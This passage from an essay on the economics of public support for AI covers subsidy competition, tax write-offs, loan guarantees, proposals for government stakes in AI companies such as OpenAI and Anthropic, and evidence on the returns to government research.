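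Governments also compete with each other for AI companies. Suppose a company plans to build a data centre in one of two countries, and each government thinks the centre would be worth $3 billion to its economy. They will outbid each other until the subsidy approaches $3 billion, so the winner gains almost nothing. If both had refused to pay, the company would still have built the centre, and one country would have had the full benefit without paying a subsidy. Companies understand this, and the AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the US government doesn't give it enough support.

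A subsidy is easier to defend if it leads to construction that would not otherwise happen. But when chips are scarce, governments that subsidise data centres at the same time are partly bidding against each other, and some of the money goes to chipmakers. Nvidia has encouraged countries to build what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning AI based on their own infrastructure and data. The institute points out that this gives Nvidia customers beyond the few American cloud companies it depends on.

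Most countries cannot afford enough computing power to reach the frontier. The European Commission's planned gigafactories would each hold about 100,000 chips, while the American project that Berg and Ho imagined would use the equivalent of 27 million. Even allowing for newer chips, a gigafactory would be tiny by comparison. It could still train specialised models and give European researchers some independence from American suppliers.

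A country without a leading AI developer depends on foreign developers to sell it access. It can choose between American companies as long as several compete. But if the US government merged them, access would depend on diplomacy, and the government could withhold it to put pressure on an ally.

The atomic monopoly had this effect on Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The 1946 Act ended most of the wartime cooperation, and in January 1947 British ministers decided to build a bomb of their own, which they tested in 1952. They might have done so anyway for the influence it would bring, but the Act gave them no reason to rely on American goodwill.

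Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes a different kind of state project, for the case in which AGI might lead to a world government. A coalition of democracies would run the project temporarily and give other countries major benefits and credible promises that nobody would later violate their sovereignty. Those promises would be hard to make credible, because the coalition would have much less need to keep them once it had AGI.

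Countries that don't trust such promises could use China's open models instead. *AI State of Play* (2025), a review by the consultancy DGA Group, predicts that state support for these models will help Chinese companies win customers in developing countries. If an American project restricted foreign sales, those companies would probably gain more customers.

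## What would taxpayers pay, and what could they get back?

Taxpayers already support American AI, mostly through tax breaks, and the lasting cost is modest next to what companies spend. They could lose far more if the government guaranteed the industry's debts or rescued it after a crash. In return for their support, they could get shares, tax revenue and useful research. Government research has often brought good returns in the past, but usually in fields where private money was scarcer than it is in AI.

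### Five ways to pay

| Channel | How the federal budget records it | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | As spending, when the government pays | About $450 million in Genesis research awards |
| Tax breaks | As lower revenue, with no line for spending | Immediate write-offs for equipment: about $363 billion over ten years, for all industries |
| Loans and guarantees | As the expected lifetime loss, at the start | $1 billion loan to restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft |
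| Share purchases | Usually as spending, at the full price | $8.9 billion for shares in Intel |
| Rescues | Usually not at all until the crisis | None for AI so far |

The cost of a tax break is easy to misjudge. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21%. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $420 million in tax each year. If it can deduct the whole price at once, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The government collects the same total in both cases, but the immediate deduction delays some of the revenue. At 5% interest, that delay is worth about $190 million to the company, or 2% of the price.

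A July 2025 law made immediate write-offs permanent for most equipment. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the ten-year cost at about $363 billion, and put a similar rule for domestic research at about $141 billion. Neither estimate separates out AI. But American investment in computers and data centres is about $390 billion a year higher than it would be at its old share of GDP. If all of that extra investment qualified, and the companies had enough profit to use the deductions, they would pay about $65 billion less tax in the first year. The lasting cost to the government would be about $7 billion. The true figures are lower because data-centre buildings don't qualify.

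More than 30 states also exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million this way in fiscal 2023, according to its legislature's auditors, and Texas has projected a loss of about $1 billion for 2025. The states do not recover this revenue. Virginia's auditors thought most of the companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption. The alternative is usually another state, so the states are bidding against each other for data centres, much as countries do.

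### A guarantee that looks free

Guarantees are the most tempting of these channels because a government can offer one without spending anything at first. Suppose it guarantees $300 billion of AI companies' debt. There is a 10% chance that the companies default, and in that case the lenders would lose 60% of their money. The expected cost to taxpayers is:

$300 billion × 0.10 × 0.60 = $18 billion

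The $18 billion is an expected cost. The government has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $180 billion. Economists call this a contingent liability, a cost the state bears only if some event occurs.

Under a US law of 1990, the government must record this cost of roughly $18 billion in its budget when it signs the guarantee. That is much better than recording nothing, but if officials charge the companies a fee of 6% of the debt, which raises $18 billion, the recorded cost falls to zero. Taxpayers still face a one in ten chance of losing $162 billion. A private insurer would want more than 6% to take that risk, because the companies would probably default in a bad recession, when the money would be hardest to find. The official estimate leaves out this extra charge for risk, so it makes guarantees look cheaper than they are.

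The risk to taxpayers also depends on whether the borrowers would default together. If the same $300 billion were split into ten loans of $30 billion, each with an independent 10% chance of default, the expected cost would still be $18 billion, but there would be a 99% chance that taxpayers lost no more than $54 billion. They would lose $180 billion only if all ten borrowers defaulted, a chance of about one in ten billion. AI borrowers are unlikely to be so independent, because they buy the same chips, sell to the same customers and often invest in one another.

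### What the Bank of England is worried about

The Bank of England raises a similar concern in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. In a circular arrangement, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

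The large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Adding chipmakers and data-centre operators brings the total above the borrowing of some large governments, including Britain's. The Bank of England expects it to rise again in 2027.

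The debt in the guarantee example is therefore about the size of one year's borrowing by these companies, but the 10% chance of default would be much too high for most of them. Microsoft and Google, for example, have very profitable businesses that don't depend on AI. The risk is greater for data-centre developers with one or two tenants, and for AI developers that still spend more than they earn.

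The Bank also warns that government debt is rising faster than national income around the world, leaving governments less able to respond to future shocks. A guarantee would make this worse, and it would come due just as an AI crash cut tax revenue from companies and share sales. An extra $180 billion would have increased the 2025 US federal deficit by about a tenth.

### Does anyone want a backstop?

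In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She withdrew the word the same day because the reaction was so bad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He pointed out that the country had at least five leading developers, so if one failed, others would take its place.

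OpenAI's position was narrower than it sounded. A few days before Friar's remark, it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer loans and guarantees to manufacturers in the AI supply chain. Altman defended guarantees for chip factories as industrial policy that would benefit the whole country. That argument has some merit, since a chip factory can serve many customers. But if a crash ruined the customers of a factory that makes AI chips, the factory would struggle to repay its loan, so taxpayers would still be relying on demand for AI.

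Sacks's argument holds for a company that fails through its own mistakes. It doesn't cover investors losing confidence in all five companies at once, when a government would be under most pressure to act. That pressure might come from outside the AI companies. In 2008 the US government rescued banks largely to protect everyone who depended on them, and insurers and pension funds now hold AI debt.

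Rescues sometimes make money. The US government made about $23 billion on its rescue of the insurer AIG, but lost about $11 billion on General Motors. Even a profit does not show that a rescue was cheap, because taxpayers carried an enormous risk. Companies that expect to be rescued also borrow more and choose investments less carefully, which is an example of Kornai's soft budget constraint.

### Shares for the public

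The government could instead ask for a share of the gains. OpenAI first pitched this to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Semafor. In April 2026 the company proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in growth from AI, according to The Decoder.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off levy of 50% on AI companies, payable in shares. He argues that companies built AI out of the work of countless writers and artists, so the public should share in the wealth (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware.

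Donald Trump then took up the idea too. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, and he promised that the public would become "very rich". Four people told the Washington Examiner that some of the companies he claimed to be talking to were surprised to hear it (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

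His cabinet disagreed on the design. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the 2025 tax law created for American children. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which would hold the shares for the country. Semafor reported that no decision had been made, that Microsoft and Meta had responded coolly, and that some Republican senators were sceptical.

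The first specific figure came in early July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund modelled loosely on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes.

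### How rich would the public become?

Taxpayers would not get much back under OpenAI's plan. $42.6 billion divided among roughly 342 million Americans is about $125 per person, once. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reached a value of $1 trillion and gave 5%, the figure would be about $290.

Sanders's plan would create a $7 trillion fund, or about $20,500 per American. A $1,000 dividend would take just under 5% of the fund each year, which is ambitious but possible if AI shares keep rising. Raising the $7 trillion would be harder. If the fund is to hold half of the companies' value, they must be worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic would account for perhaps a seventh of that. Most of the rest would have to come from large listed technology companies, which many Americans already own through their pensions. The levy would still redistribute wealth, because rich people own far more shares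 than poor people, but part of the money would come from the public's own pensions.

Neither plan would produce much cash soon. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, told Semafor that he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". A fund could sell some shares each year to pay people, but it would then receive less of any later gains.

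Critics on the left and the right also object that the United States has no surplus to invest. Norway built its fund by saving oil revenue, whereas Washington would have to borrow. This is a good objection to buying shares but a much weaker one to OpenAI's plan, because a government doesn't need to borrow to accept shares as a gift. It could just as well sell those shares, though, and reduce its debt.

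The government already has a claim on these companies' profits through corporate tax at 21%, though discussions of stakes tend to leave this out. A 5% shareholding would entitle it to 5% of what remains after tax, or about 4% of pre-tax profits. Raising the tax rate to 25% would bring in about the same extra share, without requiring officials to choose companies or decide when to sell. One advantage of shares over the tax is that they gain value as soon as investors expect large profits, even before the company makes any.

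### Anthropic sets up its own fund

Anthropic's position has moved from supporting public ownership in principle to setting up a fund that it controls. In June it published a policy framework that mentioned sovereign wealth funds and "pre-distributive" capital accounts, which would give people assets before they lose their jobs instead of compensating them afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei wrote at the time that the main challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

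After the news of OpenAI's offer in July, an unnamed source denied that Anthropic had discussed a government stake, and the company declined to comment. On 18 October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve. The board may choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At three times the baseline value, the fund could have received a total of 13% of the shares if each rise is measured from the baseline, or 9% if each is measured from the previous step.

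The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public would have no legal claim on it. Anthropic says it chose this form to allow different kinds of giving, including large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would benefit. It also reports that this and earlier pledges would commit about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit.

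Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, urged Anthropic to give shares to the public and then pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin asked Anthropic whether it would do the same but got no answer (*Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, 2026).

By early December 2026, the companies had promised more than the government had planned. The US government had not announced a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill.

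### Is a public stake a disguised bailout?

The Decoder expected critics to see OpenAI's offer as insurance against its bad bets, because a government that owns part of a company is more likely to rescue it. Zuckerman suspects more broadly that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and Chinese competition.

OpenAI was offering the government a valuable gift while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, so it may have hoped to influence that decision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises two other possible motives, winning Trump's favour and securing government contracts. Altman could easily have such motives and also want to share the gains.

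Suppose a rescue would cost taxpayers $180 billion, as in the guarantee example, and OpenAI's gift is worth $42.6 billion. By this rough calculation, the bailout objection would outweigh the value of the gift if accepting it raised the chance of a rescue by more than about 24 percentage points, which seems like a lot for a 5% stake. A government would also be irrational to spend $180 billion to protect shares worth about a quarter as much.

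But governments have other reasons to rescue companies, and owning a stake could add to them. If every American child had AI shares in an account with the president's name on it, a fall in their value would be a political problem out of proportion to the money. Bessent's design would therefore probably make a rescue more likely than Lutnick's, although it would also do more to make people feel they owned the shares. A stake in a single company would create the most pressure to protect it.

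A government could reduce the danger by passing a law that bars the fund from ever buying more shares, lending to the companies or guaranteeing their debts. A later Congress could repeal the law, and might do so in a panic.

### What the Intel deal did differently

The government's stake in Intel is the obvious precedent, but it began as grants. Intel was due $8.9 billion under the CHIPS Act and a related defence programme, and in August 2025 it agreed to give the government 433 million shares in return for that money.

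| | Intel | OpenAI's reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the government gives | $8.9 billion that it had already promised as grants | Nothing in cash |
| What it gets | 9.9% of the shares, at $20.47 each | 5% of the shares |
| Further shares | An option on another 5%, if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories | None reported |
| Who holds the stake | The federal government | A public wealth fund |
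| Status | Done | Reported offer |

For taxpayers, the Intel deal was better than a grant in one respect, because they got shares for money the government was otherwise going to give away. At the end of 2025 Intel's shares traded at about $37, which made the stake worth about $16 billion on paper. But the CHIPS Act grants had come with conditions, including a right to share in unexpectedly high profits, and the government gave up some of them in the deal. If the purpose of the money was to get factories built, those conditions may have been worth more than the shares.

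The case for taking shares in return for public money goes back further than Intel. In 2009 and 2010 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar panel maker Solyndra and lent $465 million to Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost nearly all of the money. Tesla repaid its loan early, with interest, and later became worth more than $1 trillion. A lender bears most of the loss when a company fails but gets only interest when it succeeds. A government that makes risky loans should therefore expect to lose money unless it also gets shares or charges high interest.

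That argument applies to companies that need public money. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have raised money from investors, and Rinehart points out that their valuations are so high that the government would have to spend far more than it did on Intel to get a meaningful stake. Unless it receives shares as a gift or through a tax, the government has little to offer in exchange except contracts, permits and regulation, and it should not make a habit of trading regulation for shares.

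### What has government research returned?

Most of the benefit from public research comes as new companies, better products and higher output, which the government then taxes, rather than as dividends to the Treasury. Four recent studies estimate this benefit, but their findings don't all agree.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War and which managed the bomb research before the Army took over. The office placed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $500 million. For each county and field of technology, they measured the share of wartime patents that came from this research, then compared later patenting in places with higher and lower shares. The heavily funded places pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s. They also had more high-technology companies and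 jobs. This is good evidence that brief public funding can have lasting local effects. It is weaker evidence of a national gain, since some of those inventors would have been productive somewhere else.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied how NASA spending during the space race affected local manufacturing. NASA probably gave contracts to places that were going to grow anyway, so Kantor and Whalley used declassified American intelligence on Soviet space technology to identify places that already had expertise in the same technologies before the race began. These places received NASA money because of what the Soviets were doing, not because of their own prospects. Manufacturing output, employment and investment all rose in their space-related industries, but the gains were only about as large as those from other kinds of government spending.

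Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied whether public research money replaces private money. They compared industries across rich countries and companies in France. To isolate the effect of public funding, they used changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars and diplomacy than on any industry's prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by about 5%. Economists call this crowding in, the opposite of crowding out. The extra research also raised productivity.

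Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied how federal research affects the whole American economy. They went through the postwar research budgets of five federal agencies and picked out large changes unrelated to the state of the economy. Business productivity rose after increases in civilian research, though it took many years. They estimate a return of 140% to 210%, meaning an extra dollar of government research capital raises output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year. Federal taxes take about 17% of GDP, so the Treasury would get back 24 to 36 cents a year for each dollar and recover the cost in about three to four years once the benefits arrived. That is a very good return, even though research loses value over time and this calculation ignores the wait for the benefits.

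They found no comparable gain from defence research, but Moretti and his colleagues found that it raised productivity in the industries that received it. Both findings could be right, since an industry can benefit without the effect being large enough to see in the whole economy. Still, the lack of a comparable gain across the economy is a reason to doubt that a military AI programme would pay for itself. A secret programme would probably do worse, because other companies can't build on results they never see.

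### Do those returns carry over to AI?

Some estimates of how public research funding affects private spending clearly can't be applied to AI. If a government spends $5 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $200 billion, a 10% increase in public money would be $500 million. Moretti and his colleagues estimate that such an increase would raise private spending by 5%, which here would be $10 billion, or $20 for every extra public dollar. That isn't credible, because their estimate comes from industries in which the government paid for a substantial share of the research, and it doesn't hold where that share is tiny.

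The best evidence on this question comes from studies of much smaller sums. Sabrina Howell studied Energy Department grants to small companies by comparing applicants that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and the effect was larger for companies that found it hard to raise money. Later grants of about $1 million had no such effect. Scott Wallsten's older study of the same kind of programme found that grants replaced money the companies would have spent themselves.

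If AI works the same way, a grant could do a lot of good for a university group or a new company with an unusual method, but would make no noticeable difference to a frontier AI firm. Genesis awards mostly go to teams outside such firms, so they at least reach recipients who might need the money.

Companies will not pay for some useful research, such as public datasets and independent safety tests, however rich they are. That work remains just as valuable to the public when investors are enthusiastic about AI, and the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for civilian research come partly from work of this kind.

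### What would the money displace?

A large programme would displace some other investment as well as adding to the total. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make loans more expensive for governments, households and other businesses. If the US government borrowed another $130 billion a year for AI, it would add to that pressure, and people would build fewer factories and houses.

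The number of researchers is even harder to increase quickly than the supply of loans. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that when the US government spent more on research, much of the money went to higher pay for existing scientists and engineers. He estimated that studies which ignore this overstate the effect of public research spending by 30% to 50%. AI researchers are scarcer than most engineers, and companies already pay a few of them tens of millions of dollars. A state that tried to outbid those companies would mostly raise the pay of people who are already rich, and universities, which can't match such salaries, would lose even more staff.

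The same money would displace very little in a slump, but a government would then have to decide which idle capacity was worth saving and which should never have been built.

Other public research may be the most likely to lose funding. The White House wanted to pay for its new AI office in 2027 by taking $1.2 billion from the Energy Department's Office of Science. If the Office of Science's research earns the average return that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, $1.2 billion of it eventually adds $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion to output every year. Taxpayers would have gained from the switch only if the AI office had earned a higher return.
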